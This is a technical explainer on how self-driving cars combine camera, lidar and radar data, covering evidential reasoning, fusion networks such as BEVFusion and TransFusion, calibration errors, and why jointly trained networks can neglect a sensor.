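Self-driving cars used belief masses as early as 2007. According to *Fusion of neural networks, for LIDAR-based evidential road mapping* (2021), a car named Caroline used a grid of them, called an evidential grid, in that year's DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition for self-driving vehicles. The same paper points out that a cell free of obstacles is not necessarily drivable, since it may be part of a lawn. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combined lidar and radar data in an evidential grid and used the grid as input to a driving planner.

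Richter, Bieder and colleagues (2022), in *Sensor Data Fusion in Top-View Grid Maps using Evidential Reasoning*, compared combination rules on KITTI-360, a set of recordings of real drives in Germany. They merged a lidar grid with one from a stereo camera, which estimates distance from two images. In one scene, the stereo software placed a car too near, so it reported occupied cells where the lidar measured free road. Dempster's rule left much of the mass on "car", and Yager's rule moved it to "unknown". The researchers' own rule gives each sensor a credibility between 0 and 1, which it uses only when the sensors conflict, and it correctly marked most of those cells as free.

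To choose the credibilities, Richter and colleagues tried every combination in steps of 0.1 on 50 frames. The best was 1 for the lidar and 0 for the stereo camera, so the lidar prevails when the two conflict. This raised the overlap between the merged grid and the reference map by 0.41 percentage points compared with Dempster's rule. That gain is averaged over all cells, including the majority where the sensors agreed, so the effect on cells where they disagreed must have been larger.

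People had labelled the reference map using lidar data, so the test was bound to favour the lidar, as Richter and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that fusion improved the overlap by 6.2% for cars, 8.8% for two-wheelers and 21.3% for pedestrians, which they attribute to better conflict resolution. But these figures compare the merged grid with the stereo camera alone, so they include the whole effect of adding a lidar, not just the effect of resolving conflicts better.

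Berlenko and Krinkin found that the choice of sensor values affected their results more than the choice between Dempster's rule and log-odds. They noticed that earlier studies had set the sensor values separately for each method, so one method might have received stronger evidence. In their first experiment, with three simulated robots, belief masses gave 12% sharper boundaries between free and occupied areas than log-odds did. After they matched the inputs so that a single reading gave the same probability under both methods, belief masses gave boundaries 22% less sharp than log-odds did.

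With matched inputs, log-odds classified 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points more cells correctly than Dempster's rule in all 15 runs of each simulation and in lidar recordings from two buildings. This made no practical difference to path planning, since maps from both methods led to a route in 99.8% of 500 attempts. Yager's rule produced boundaries 24 to 31% less sharp than Dempster's. When Berlenko and Krinkin matched the inputs with a different formula, Dempster's rule gave slightly sharper boundaries than log-odds, and the two were equally accurate.

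These tests used indoor robots with one type of sensor and scored only the final probability of each cell. They show that belief masses do not make a grid more accurate, but they did not test the main reason for using masses, which is to distinguish contradictory evidence from a lack of evidence.

Schumann and colleagues did use that distinction. Their grid has four categories instead of the usual three. A cell is "unknown" if its uncertainty is above 0.3. Otherwise, it is "free" if its probability of being occupied is at most 0.2, "occupied" if that probability is at least 0.8, and "conflicting" if it is in between. The cell with masses of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11 would count as conflicting.

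The occupancy grid was tested on a simulated car with two lidars, one of them deliberately misaligned. The degradation score is the share of conflicting cells among all conflicting and occupied cells within 15 metres, with nearer cells counting more. It rose with the size of the misalignment in all five test environments. In one scene, a 5-degree misalignment gave a score of about 0.09. But two correctly aligned lidars with a lower resolution scored about 0.07 in another scene, because some beams hit a fence and others passed through its gaps. The score can therefore indicate a problem with the car's view of its surroundings, but it does not show whether a misaligned sensor is the cause.

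The planner in the same study could route the car through distant conflicting cells for a penalty, assuming that some conflicts would shrink as the car approached. It treated conflicting cells within 5 metres as occupied. This let the simulated car through a narrow passage that an ordinary grid showed as blocked. The method suits slow manoeuvres, because a car at motorway speed covers 5 metres in about a sixth of a second.

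### Combining classes over time

A tracker can apply the same rules to an object's class, combining each new classification with the result so far. The choice of rule affects how quickly the tracker changes the class it assigns to the object.

Suppose a tracker assigns a mass of 0.999 to "vehicle" and 0.001 to "pedestrian", and then each new frame gives 0.8 to "pedestrian" and 0.2 to "vehicle". Under Dempster's rule, the odds in favour of "vehicle" fall by a factor of four per frame, so "pedestrian" takes the lead in the fifth frame. Under proportional redistribution, it leads after two frames, because the rule gives part of the conflicting mass back to "pedestrian". *Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules* compares the two rules for this task and favours proportional redistribution. However, two bad frames are also enough for this rule to relabel a real vehicle as a pedestrian.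 Labels that keep changing can do harm, as they did in the Tempe crash.

Belief masses easily accommodate sensors that cannot recognise classes. Radar had no class information in the tests of *All Weather Perception* (2016), so a tracker would give it a mass of 1 on "unknown", which leaves the other sensors' result unchanged. Averaging in the radar would weaken that result.

Many trackers use a simpler rule. *CLIFE* (2026), a roadside system with a camera and a lidar, uses the class from the sensor with the higher confidence, or from the camera in a tie. In Zadeh's example, where both sensors have a confidence of 0.99, it would choose "pedestrian". That is a reasonable answer, but the other sensor's conflicting evidence has no effect on the result.

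Measured benefits of the more elaborate rules are hard to find. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) tested Dempster-Shafer fusion for detecting drones with several sensors and found no advantage over standard fusion. In one experiment, training the networks to output evidence instead of ordinary scores raised classification accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, but the resulting measure of uncertainty was no better at identifying errors than one calculated from ordinary probabilities. Detecting drones against the sky is a different problem from detecting traffic, so these results are only indirect evidence about cars.

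### Where reliability values come from

Discounting and credibility rules depend on numbers that someone has to supply. *Accurate Training Data for Occupancy Map Prediction in Automated Driving* (2024) sets its belief masses from how often the sensor reports an occupied cell as free and how often it reports a free cell as occupied. *Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion* uses labelled training data to calculate a sensor's reliability as one minus half the average squared error of its probabilities. A sensor that always gives 0.8 to the right class and 0.2 to one wrong class would have a reliability of 0.96. The method then lowers this value for any report that puts a lot of mass on "unknown".

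Small errors in these reliability values can decide the outcome. With both reliabilities at 0.9, Zadeh's example ended in a tie between "pedestrian" and "vehicle" at 0.47. If the camera's reliability is 0.95 instead, "pedestrian" rises to 0.65 and "vehicle" falls to 0.31. The shift is this large because the camera's assumed error rate has halved, from 10% to 5%, and when two confident sensors contradict each other, the result depends mostly on the ratio of the two sensors' assumed error rates.

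In the motorway example, too, the same sensor reports can give different results depending on the reliability assigned to each sensor. Suppose the radar assigns a belief mass of 0.8 to "occupied" and the camera assigns 0.8 to "free", with the rest on "unknown". If both sensors have a reliability of 0.9, the probability of an obstacle is 0.50. If the software lowers the camera's reliability to 0.3 because of low sun, the probability rises to 0.79. If it instead lowers the radar's reliability to 0.3, perhaps because engineers tuned the software on drives through tunnels that produced many false radar detections, the probability falls to 0.21.

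Fixed credibilities can be dangerous. Suppose the lidar assigns 0.8 to "free" and the stereo camera assigns 0.8 to "occupied". With the credibilities that Richter and colleagues chose, their rule gives 0.71 to "free" and 0.11 to "occupied". This is the right result if the stereo software has misjudged a distance, but if a black car returns too little laser light to be detected, the same calculation treats a real obstacle as free space.

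A single reliability value per sensor is not enough, because reliability changes with the conditions. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) makes this point and uses past mistakes to adjust its weights. After a wrong decision, its method recalculates the result without each source that was wrong, and penalises a source more if removing it changes the result a lot. This requires the right answer, which is seldom available to a car on the road. The reliability record that Liu and colleagues keep doesn't need the right answer, but it can penalise the only sensor that is right. Some neural networks learn to adjust the weights based on the sensor data.

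*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping a separate reliability for each situation. Three yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, strong wind and darkness, make eight situations. The evidence comes from field data, for example from software that runs in the car without controlling it. If it is unclear whether it is raining, the method divides each new success or failure among the situations that may apply.

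An overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness. If a camera network detects 98% of pedestrians in clear weather but 60% in heavy rain, and 5% of pedestrians appear in heavy rain, its overall rate is 96%. Software that uses this figure will trust the camera far too much in the rain. Herd and colleagues tested their method on a detector trained on a large set of recorded drives, and report that it revealed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall rate did not show.

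Dividing the data also leaves less of it for each situation. *CUBICS* represents this as uncertainty. Eight successes in ten trials give a belief of 0.67 that the detector works, 0.17 that it does not, and 0.17 on "unknown". With 800 successes in 1,000 trials, the unknown share falls to 0.002. Rare conditions may never yield that many trials. If a sensor is right in 90 out of 100 labelled cases from heavy rain at night, its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.84 to 0.96. That range includes both 0.90 and 0.95, and the difference between those two values decided whether the earlier example ended in a tie or a clear lead for "pedestrian".

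## Combining raw data or features in one neural network

A neural network that receives data from several sensors at once can learn how to combine the data without anyone specifying how reliable each sensor is. It learns from recorded drives in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. During training, software compares the network's boxes with theirs and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, to reduce the errors. BEVFusion, a widely used example, has about 41 million weights.

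The main difficulty is that a camera image is organised by direction and lidar data by position in space. Network designs differ mostly in how they combine the two.

### Attaching image information to lidar points

Lidar points carry little information about what kind of object they belong to. *PointPainting* (Vora, Lang and colleagues, 2019) shows a scene where a pedestrian and a pole 25 metres away look almost the same in the lidar data but are easy to tell apart in the camera image. The paper's method copies class information from the image to the lidar points.

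A network first gives every pixel a score for each class, which for nuScenes means ten object classes plus background. The program then calculates which pixel each lidar point falls on, allowing for the car's movement between the lidar reading and the photograph. It appends that pixel's 11 scores to the point's five values (three coordinates, the strength of the return and the time). An ordinary lidar detector, trained on these 16-value points, outputs boxes.

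This raised the mean average precision of one lidar detector on nuScenes from 40.1 to 46.4. The gain was 16.8 points for traffic cones and 10.1 for bicycles, but only 1.9 for cars, which the detector already recognised well.

PointPainting has a crude rule for when two cameras disagree. A lidar point in the overlap of two camera views falls on a pixel in each image, and the program picks one pixel's scores at random. Vora and colleagues suggested choosing the more decisive scores instead but did not test this.

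The trained detector resolves disagreements between the camera and the lidar. For the van with a photograph of a cyclist on its doors, the lidar points would have high "cyclist" scores but lie on a flat surface as wide as a van. The detector's weights determine whether the scores or the shape counts for more.

Beuck and colleagues point out that painting helps only objects that already have lidar points, so the camera cannot add an object by itself. The method also leaves most of the image unused. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) report in *BEVFusion* that with a 32-beam lidar, fewer than 5% of camera features match a lidar point.

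### Projecting both sensors into a bird's-eye view

BEVFusion keeps all the camera features by moving them into a bird's-eye view, a grid seen from above, which lidar data fit easily. It works as follows:

1. A network divides each of six camera images into 32 by 88 patches and computes a list of features for each patch.
2. For every patch, it estimates how probable each of 118 distances is, from 1 to 60 metres in half-metre steps. It places a copy of the patch's features at each distance along the line of sight, scaled by the probability. This creates about 2 million points.
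3. It combines the features of all points that fall in the same grid cell, which may be 0.4 metres wide.
4. A separate network computes features from the lidar points and flattens them into the same kind of grid.
5. The program joins the camera and lidar features of each cell into one list, and convolution layers mix each cell with its neighbours.
6. The final layers produce a map of scores for each class, whose peaks mark the centres of objects, and estimate each object's size, heading and velocity.

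If the network's distance estimate for a car is split between 20 and 21 metres, it places the car's camera features in several grid cells, and the lidar features can show which cell is right.

Step 3 used to take more than half a second, during which a car on a motorway travels 15 metres. Liu, Tang and colleagues cut the whole conversion to 12 milliseconds.

### An object that only the radar reports

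In the motorway example, the radar reports a stationary object 120 metres ahead, but the camera image shows an empty lane. BEVFusion was designed for cameras and lidar, but other networks put radar features into the same kind of bird's-eye-view grid.

A typical research grid would be too small for this situation. *GraphBEV++* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which builds on BEVFusion's code, uses a grid that reaches 54 metres in each direction, but the car needs 75 metres to stop under firm braking. So suppose the grid reaches 150 metres.

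The radar return adds features to the cells around 120 metres, indicating a strong, stationary reflection. The image patches for that stretch of road show asphalt and add their features to the same cells. The network combines all these features through many layers of weighted sums and produces a score for each cell.

A miniature network with two inputs shows what happens to the disagreement. Let r be the strength of the radar's evidence for an object and c the strength of the camera's, both between 0 and 1, and suppose that training produced this formula:

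score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2r + 4c − 3)))

| Radar, r | Camera, c | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

In the first row, the motorway example, software that keeps only objects with a score above 0.5 reports an empty lane, and the car does not brake. If training had given the radar a weight of 4 instead of 2, the same measurements would have produced a score of 0.73 and a box. The camera outranks the radar because of the weights, not because of an explicit rule in the program. In a real network, this effect is spread over so many weights that an engineer cannot identify it by inspecting them.

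The output also does not show whether the sensors disagreed. In the table, a score of 0.73 can mean that the camera detected an object and the radar did not, or that both found some evidence of it. The software that plans the car's path receives only a class, score, position, size, heading and velocity for each object that meets the threshold, and nothing for objects below it.

The network receives the image features themselves, which differ between glare and clearly visible asphalt. It could therefore learn to rely less on the camera in low sun, if its training recordings include enough such cases.

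### Object queries and attention

*TransFusion* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses a short list of candidate objects, called object queries, to decide which parts of the image to use. Each query has a position and a list of features. The network computes a map of likely object centres from the lidar data, makes a query for each of the highest peaks, and turns each query into a rough box.

It then projects the box into the camera image and collects image features by a calculation called attention. In its standard form, the weight of image feature j is

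a<sub>j</sub> = exp(q·k<sub>j</sub>/√d) / Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(q·k<sub>i</sub>/√d)

where the network computes the list of numbers q from the query and k<sub>j</sub> from the image feature, and d is the length of each list. The better q and k<sub>j</sub> match, the larger the weight. TransFusion also multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks with distance from the centre of the projected box. The weighted sum of the image features goes back into the query, and a final layer turns the query into a finished box.

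PointPainting ties a lidar point to a single pixel, but a query can also draw on the pixels around the expected place, which Bai and colleagues call soft association.

Starting from lidar peaks favors the lidar, because an object without a query never receives any image features. To reduce this bias, TransFusion averages the lidar map with a second map that includes camera features. An overturned trailer that scores 0.1 on the lidar map and 0.7 on the combined map would get 0.4, which may be enough for a query. Averaging the maps raised mean average precision on the nuScenes validation recordings from 64.8 to 65.6.

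Adding camera images to the lidar-only version of TransFusion raised its score on the nuScenes test set from 65.5 to 68.9. On the Waymo Open Dataset, a similar score that also takes heading into account rose only from 64.9 to 65.5. Bai and colleagues suspect that Waymo's denser lidar data and broader classes left less for the camera to contribute.

A later network, MV2DFusion, gives each sensor its own queries. *All You Need for Object Detection* explains that a camera detector and a lidar detector each propose objects, and attention layers then exchange information within and between the two sets. An object that only the camera detects therefore still gets a query. The design resembles object-level fusion, except that each proposal keeps its features until the network has compared it with the others.

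Attention weights show where in the image the network took its features from, but not whether those features supported or contradicted the lidar data. The final list of boxes does not include the weights.

### Adding radar

Radar data are harder to add because they are sparse and ordinary automotive radar gives little or no information about height. A radar return could therefore belong anywhere in a column of the image. According to Wei and colleagues, early networks such as CRF-Net extended each radar point vertically in the image and learned how far to extend it.

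Later designs use radar for the two things it measures well, distance and radial speed. *RLG-TPV* (2026) corrects the camera's distance estimates with radar distances and uses radial speed to update features from earlier frames. If a car is approaching at 15 metres per second, its features from half a second ago belong 7.5 metres closer, and the network can move them there before combining the frames.

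4D radar measures height as well as distance, horizontal direction and radial speed. This helps with the motorway example, where the stationary object may be a bridge. At 120 metres, the underside of a bridge 5 metres above the road is about 2 degrees above the horizontal from a radar at bumper height, while most of a stalled lorry is lower. A radar that can measure such a small vertical angle can tell them apart before the car has to brake. A network still has to learn to use the height, and a dip in the road can shift the angle by a similar amount.

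*QSRadar* (2026) tests radar and camera fusion on MAN TruckScenes, a set of recordings from lorries with 4D radars. Its object queries select only the relevant radar data. On these recordings, the fused network scored 21.2 points higher in mean average precision than a camera-only network. Only 1.0 point of that gain came from selecting radar data instead of putting all of it into a bird's-eye-view grid.

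### Accuracy on undamaged recordings

Most of these networks compete on nuScenes. As *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains, a predicted box counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the centre of a real object of the same class. Mean average precision (mAP) averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A second score, NDS, gives half its weight to mAP and half to five kinds of error:

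NDS = (5 mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, error))) / 10

The errors are in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as whether a vehicle is parked. The formula takes mAP as a fraction, but researchers usually multiply both scores by 100.

The table gives results from 2025 and 2026 on the validation recordings. The first three rows show the highest scores for each set of sensors in Song and colleagues' comparison. The last two are from *GaussianFusion* (2026), a network that represents the scene as soft-edged blobs instead of grid cells.

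| Sensors | Network | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Refine3D | 53.9 | 62.4 |
| Camera and radar | RaCFormer with GraphBEV++ | 54.8 | Not given |
| Lidar | DGFSD | 66.8 | 71.3 |
| Camera and lidar | GaussianFusion | 71.7 | 74.0 |
| Camera and lidar, using earlier frames | GaussianFusion-T | 75.0 | 77.6 |

Adding a camera to lidar clearly helps, as it did in TransFusion. The small gap between the first two rows is weak evidence about the value of radar, because the networks differ in other ways and nuScenes used older radars than MAN TruckScenes.

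Differences of a point or two between networks mean little. *RLG-TPV* reports an mAP of 47.3 from running the released code of CRN, an earlier camera and radar network, compared with the published 49.0. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) reports an NDS of 77.2 on the separate test set, ahead of MV2DFusion's 76.7. But the NDS calculated from the errors it lists is about 76.3, which would put it behind MV2DFusion.

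The benchmark also excludes any object without a lidar or radar return, so a network gets no credit for finding an object that only the camera detects. At the 4-metre limit, a box in the neighbouring lane can count as correct, although that is a serious error for braking.

Argoverse 2, another public dataset, covers distances up to 200 metres, so it is closer to motorway conditions. In the comparison by Song and colleagues, the best network with camera and lidar scored 46.7 mAP on this dataset, compared with 42.0 for the best network with lidar alone. Argoverse 2 also has more classes than nuScenes, many of them rare, so distance alone does not explain why its scores are lower.

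### How small alignment errors misplace features

A bird's-eye-view network can combine camera and lidar features only if both end up in the right cell. If a camera is misaligned by 0.5 degrees, its features for an object 60 metres away shift sideways by 60 × tan 0.5° = 0.52 metres, which is more than one 0.4-metre cell and almost the full width of a pedestrian. At 120 metres, the shift is just over a metre.

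A timing error has the same effect when the car is turning. At 20 degrees per second, a typical rate for a street corner, a delay of 25 milliseconds turns the camera's view by half a degree relative to the lidar's.

BEVFusion is fast partly because it calculates in advance which grid cell each camera point belongs to. This works as long as the calibration stays the same. If a knock turns a camera, the program keeps adding that camera's features to the old cells until someone recalibrates it.

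Features can also end up in the wrong place when the calibration is perfect, because the network estimates camera distances. The convolution layers can absorb small shifts by mixing neighbouring cells, but larger ones cause real damage. Song and colleagues simulated misalignment between camera and lidar at five levels of severity and averaged the results:

| Network | mAP, aligned | mAP, misaligned |
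|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 60.8 |
| BEVFormer-M | 70.9 | 63.2 |
| GraphBEV++ | 70.7 | 69.3 |

The lidar-only version of TransFusion scored 65.1 on the aligned recordings, so a misaligned BEVFusion did worse than a good network with no camera.

TransFusion lost little, probably because its boxes start from lidar and its queries can search around the expected place. When Bai and colleagues shifted the sensors by a metre relative to each other, TransFusion again lost little, 0.49 points, while a version that simply joined camera and lidar features lost 2.85.

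Contradictions between sensors explain only part of the loss, because a wrong camera angle also misplaces objects relative to the car. The score of StreamPETR, which uses only cameras, fell from 45.0 to 40.8 when its cameras were misaligned.

### Correcting the alignment

GraphBEV++ adds two corrections to BEVFusion, the first of which deals with distances. The version of BEVFusion it builds on projects lidar points into the image to help estimate how far away each patch is. A small angle error can give a patch that shows a pedestrian the distance of the wall behind. GraphBEV++ also supplies the distances of neighbouring lidar points, so the right distance is probably among them. This correction alone raised the score with misaligned sensors from 60.8 to 67.4.

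The other correction learns to shift features across the grid before combining them. Used alone, it raised the score to 63.1. Using both corrections raised the score to 69.3 and added about 8 milliseconds of computing time.

Deliberately misaligning the training data is a simpler remedy. Song and colleagues found that this made two driving networks more robust to severe errors but noticeably worse on correctly aligned data.

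Narayanan and colleagues tested another learned correction. They say that calibration can drift by 0.5 to 2 degrees in use. With a calibration error of 0.5 degrees and 5 centimetres, their network lost 2.4 points of NDS without the correction and 1.4 points with it. These figures are doubtful, because they report an NDS of 73.2 for the uncorrected network before any misalignment, but the errors they list for it allow at most 67.9.

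Other methods estimate the calibration itself. *BEVCALIB* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this from ordinary driving data by comparing camera and lidar features in a bird's-eye view, whereas traditional calibration needs a controlled setting and cannot follow changes while the car is moving. *CalibBEV* (D'Addeo, Cipelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that makes a rough estimate, moves one sensor's features to match it, and then estimates the remaining error. It reduced the average error in angle by 51% on KITTI and 68% on nuScenes compared with earlier methods.

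*FlowCalib* detects a misaligned lidar using only the lidar's own data. If the lidar is turned by 0.5 degrees, a stationary post appears to drift 9 centimetres sideways for every 10 metres the car drives straight ahead. The method looks for this drift and reports which axes are misaligned, but not by how much.

An explicit estimate of sensor misalignment lets the car request a repair when the error exceeds a limit. If the fusion network only realigns its features internally, a loose sensor may go unnoticed until the error is too large to correct.

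### What driving companies have published

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes its system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A network called the Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, information about their meaning, and embeddings, which are lists of learned features. A slower vision-language model, which handles images and text, uses camera data to interpret rare situations such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a "World Decoder" that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car.

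In *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI why Waymo has a separate fusion network. The network is built for speed and accuracy because "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car.

Waymo has said little publicly about how it handles disagreements between sensors. According to Blockchain.News' *Waymo’s AI Leader Explains Sensor Fusion Model for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025), which relays a summary of a podcast interview, Vincent Vanhoucke of Waymo said that the system merges all available data and does not prioritize any one sensor. This is consistent with a trained fusion network, but sensors can have unequal influence even without a fixed ranking. In the miniature network above, the camera counted for twice as much as the radar, although no rule required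 this.

Because the encoder outputs objects as well as embeddings, other software can check its results. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo writes that a separate onboard layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Such a layer can reject a path that runs into a listed object, but if it relies on the encoder's list, it cannot protect against a lorry the encoder has missed. Waymo does not say in either article whether the layer also receives sensor data directly.

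Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, says on its website that its cameras and radars feed "early fusion", and that it will add lidar to future versions of its R2 model. According to notes published by Coconote on a company presentation, the software encodes camera pixels and radar and lidar returns, then fuses them in a shared geometric space. If the notes are accurate, this is feature-level fusion, because the software encodes the data before fusing it. Fortune (2025) reported that a Rivian executive at the same event called the camera the "main workhorse" and said that radar and lidar are critical for rare cases.

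Some companies don't require their networks to produce a list of objects. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that it had tried purely end-to-end systems, but that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. In these networks, a disagreement between sensors might show up only as a change in steering or braking, unless the developers also train the network to report objects.

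## How a trained network learns which sensor to rely on

Training adjusts a fusion network's weights to reduce errors on recorded drives, but this does not always teach the network to make the best use of every sensor. If lidar alone gives the right answer in most recordings, the network can score well while learning little from the camera, and this weakness shows only when the lidar is wrong.

### Why joint training can neglect a sensor

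Most networks learn by gradient descent, which shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on each example. For a yes-or-no output and the usual measure of error, the size of the shift is proportional to the difference between the network's score and the right answer. If an obstacle is present, the right answer is 1, so a score of 0.5 gives a difference of 0.5. If the lidar data have already raised the score to 0.99, the difference is only 0.01, and the weights that process the camera image shift about a fiftieth as far. A sensor that is easy to learn from can therefore slow learning from a harder one.

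This is a form of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy clue that happens to work on most of its training examples. For example, a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, and it did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, uses this problem as an argument against training one network on all sensors. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, the slides for a 2024 talk by the company's chief executive and its technology chief, set out a small mathematical model. The right answer y is +1 (say, an obstacle) or −1 (a clear road), with equal probability. Three sensors are each wrong with the same small probability ε, independently of one another. The network receives five numbers, all of them +1 or −1:

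- Radar: x₁ = y r₁
- Lidar: x₂ = y r₂
- Camera: x₄ and x₅, which are random, and x₃ = y r₃ x₄ x₅

Each r is −1 when that sensor is wrong and +1 otherwise. The radar and lidar numbers equal the right answer, y, apart from errors. The camera's answer is scrambled, but multiplying x₃, x₄ and x₅ recovers it, because x₄ and x₅ each appear twice in the product and cancel out. None of the three numbers is correlated with y by itself, and neither is the product of any two, so finding only part of the product doesn't help the network predict y. The scrambling represents the difficulty of learning to recognise objects in images.

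Suppose ε is 0.01. If engineers train a separate network for each sensor and take a majority vote, the vote is wrong only when at least two sensors are wrong. That happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03%. (A vote needs a yes-or-no question, so Mobileye uses another scheme, Primary-Guardian-Fallback, for outputs such as the position of a lane.)

A network trained on all five numbers learns the radar and lidar first. The table shows what the camera could still add.

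| Radar and lidar | Share of examples | Error without camera | Error with camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 98.02% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Disagree | 1.98% | 50% | 1% |
| All examples | 100% | 1% | 0.03% |

When the radar and lidar contradict each other, a network using only those two can do no better than chance, so it is wrong exactly as often as either sensor alone. The camera could settle nearly all of these contradictions, but they make up just 2% of the examples, and the other 98% provide almost no training signal for using the camera. According to the theorem on the slides, if learning the camera signal alone takes time T, joint training stays at an error of about ε for a time of T/ε, which is 100T when ε is 0.01. The slides give no proof, but the table shows why the theorem is plausible.

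### How far real networks resemble the model

Mobileye has a commercial interest in this result. It sells camera-centred systems and favours training their parts separately, while the slides associate end-to-end training with Tesla. Mobileye's account of the talk lists shortcut learning as one of three weaknesses of the end-to-end approach. The same two researchers, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, had made a similar argument in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), where they described cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training a system in meaningful parts.

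Some of the model's assumptions favour the vote. The model treats sensor errors as independent, but fog can blind the camera and the lidar together. If a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects all three, the vote's error rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%. The camera signal is also unrealistically hard to learn. Real images contain partial clues, such as edges and wheels, so a network can gradually improve at reading them. Developers often start with a camera network already trained on other images, which removes part of this difficulty before joint training begins.

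In the model, radar is easy to learn from, but real camera and radar networks don't behave as if it were. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five of them with eight kinds of image disturbance and three kinds of radar disturbance. The image disturbances generally did more harm, especially to object detection. The study attributes this to designs that centre on the camera and filter out doubtful radar data or give it less weight, so engineers' choices may be as much the cause as training.

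Research outside driving supports the general idea. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) studied why a network trained on one kind of input sometimes beats a network trained on several. They proved that when a simple network adds together the features of two inputs, joint training learns good features from only some of the inputs. The network learns the input whose features happen to better match its random starting weights. Inputs can therefore compete even when they are similarly difficult, whereas in Mobileye's model the harder signal loses.

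Huang and colleagues also trained networks to classify items from photographs, text or both. The better of the two single-input networks beat the joint network, which used both. When they tested the image part of the joint network alone, its accuracy was zero on some classes, such as "fabric", that an image-only network could recognise. Both theories concern very small networks, so they show that a network can neglect an input but not how common this is in cars.

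Networks that combine camera and lidar data depend mainly on the lidar. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) tested several on damaged nuScenes data, and all lost more accuracy when the lidar data was damaged than when the images were. *LiteFusion* (2025) calls this reliance excessive. The reliance may be partly justified, since lidar, unlike a camera, measures distance directly.

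A network's failure to use helpful camera information would be better evidence of neglect. *CCF* (2026) reports this failure in detectors where each sensor proposes its own candidate objects. The camera's candidates get weaker feedback during training and have less reliable starting positions, so the network underuses them. The harm is greatest in places or conditions that differ from the training recordings.

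### Hiding sensors during training

The simplest remedy is sensor dropout, which hides one sensor's data in randomly chosen training examples. When the lidar data are missing, the network has to learn from the camera. In Mobileye's model, hiding the radar and lidar together in 10% of the examples would raise the share of examples that require the camera from 2% to about 12%.

If the software hides each of three sensors independently with a probability of 15%, the camera is the only one left in just 1.9% of examples (0.15² × 0.85). That roughly doubles the number of examples that teach the network to use the camera, a small gain for a procedure that damages 39% of the training data.

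Narayanan and colleagues trained their camera and lidar network with a dropout probability of 15%, then tested it with one sensor missing entirely.

| Missing sensor | Share of mAP kept | Share of NDS kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 85.2% | 87.9% |
| Lidar | 67.3% | 79.7% |

The paper concludes that the network preserves "essential safety margins". A network that loses a third of its mAP without lidar may still be useful for stopping at the roadside, but the scores don't show that it would be safe. The table also compares the network only with itself, so it does not measure how much dropout helped.

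Dropout prepares a network for missing data more than for wrong data. An empty lidar input is easy to recognise, but the points lidar returns from a wall of spray look like any others. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) describes another method, ModalPatch, which predicts a sensor's missing features from earlier frames and leaves the detector unchanged. Its predictions will be least reliable for objects that have just come into view.

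### Separate branches with a gate

Another remedy is to give the network several branches, each of which can detect objects from one sensor or one combination of sensors. A gate then selects which branches to use. Each branch has to learn to detect objects from its own sensors alone, so the network cannot rely entirely on the sensor that is easiest to learn from during training.

*HydraFusion* (Malawade, Mortlock and Al Faruque, 2022) describes an early network that learns which sensors to rely on. It has seven branches, one each for the left camera, right camera, lidar and radar, and three for combinations of sensors. A small network computes features for each type of sensor, and a trained component called the gate uses them to predict how large each branch's error will be. The program then runs the three branches with the lowest predicted errors and merges their bounding boxes. The gate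 learned to make these predictions from the branches' actual errors on labelled recordings.

The recordings came from RADIATE, a dataset of real drives, some in snow, fog, rain or darkness. The test used the same 50% overlap rule as the HiLO comparison.

| Method | mAP |
|---|---|
| Radar alone | 69.4 |
| Radar and lidar features combined | 71.6 |
| All seven branches | 65.5 |
| One branch chosen by the gate | 67.3 |
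| Three branches chosen by the gate | 81.3 |

Using all seven branches gave a lower score than using radar alone, so extra sensors can lower the score if the program cannot leave out the bad ones. Choosing a single branch also scored lower than radar alone, which suggests that the gate was good at narrowing the choice but not at picking the best branch. A fixed rule that chose one branch based on the type of weather and road did better, at 77.6, but it needs an outside source, such as a weather service, to supply the conditions.

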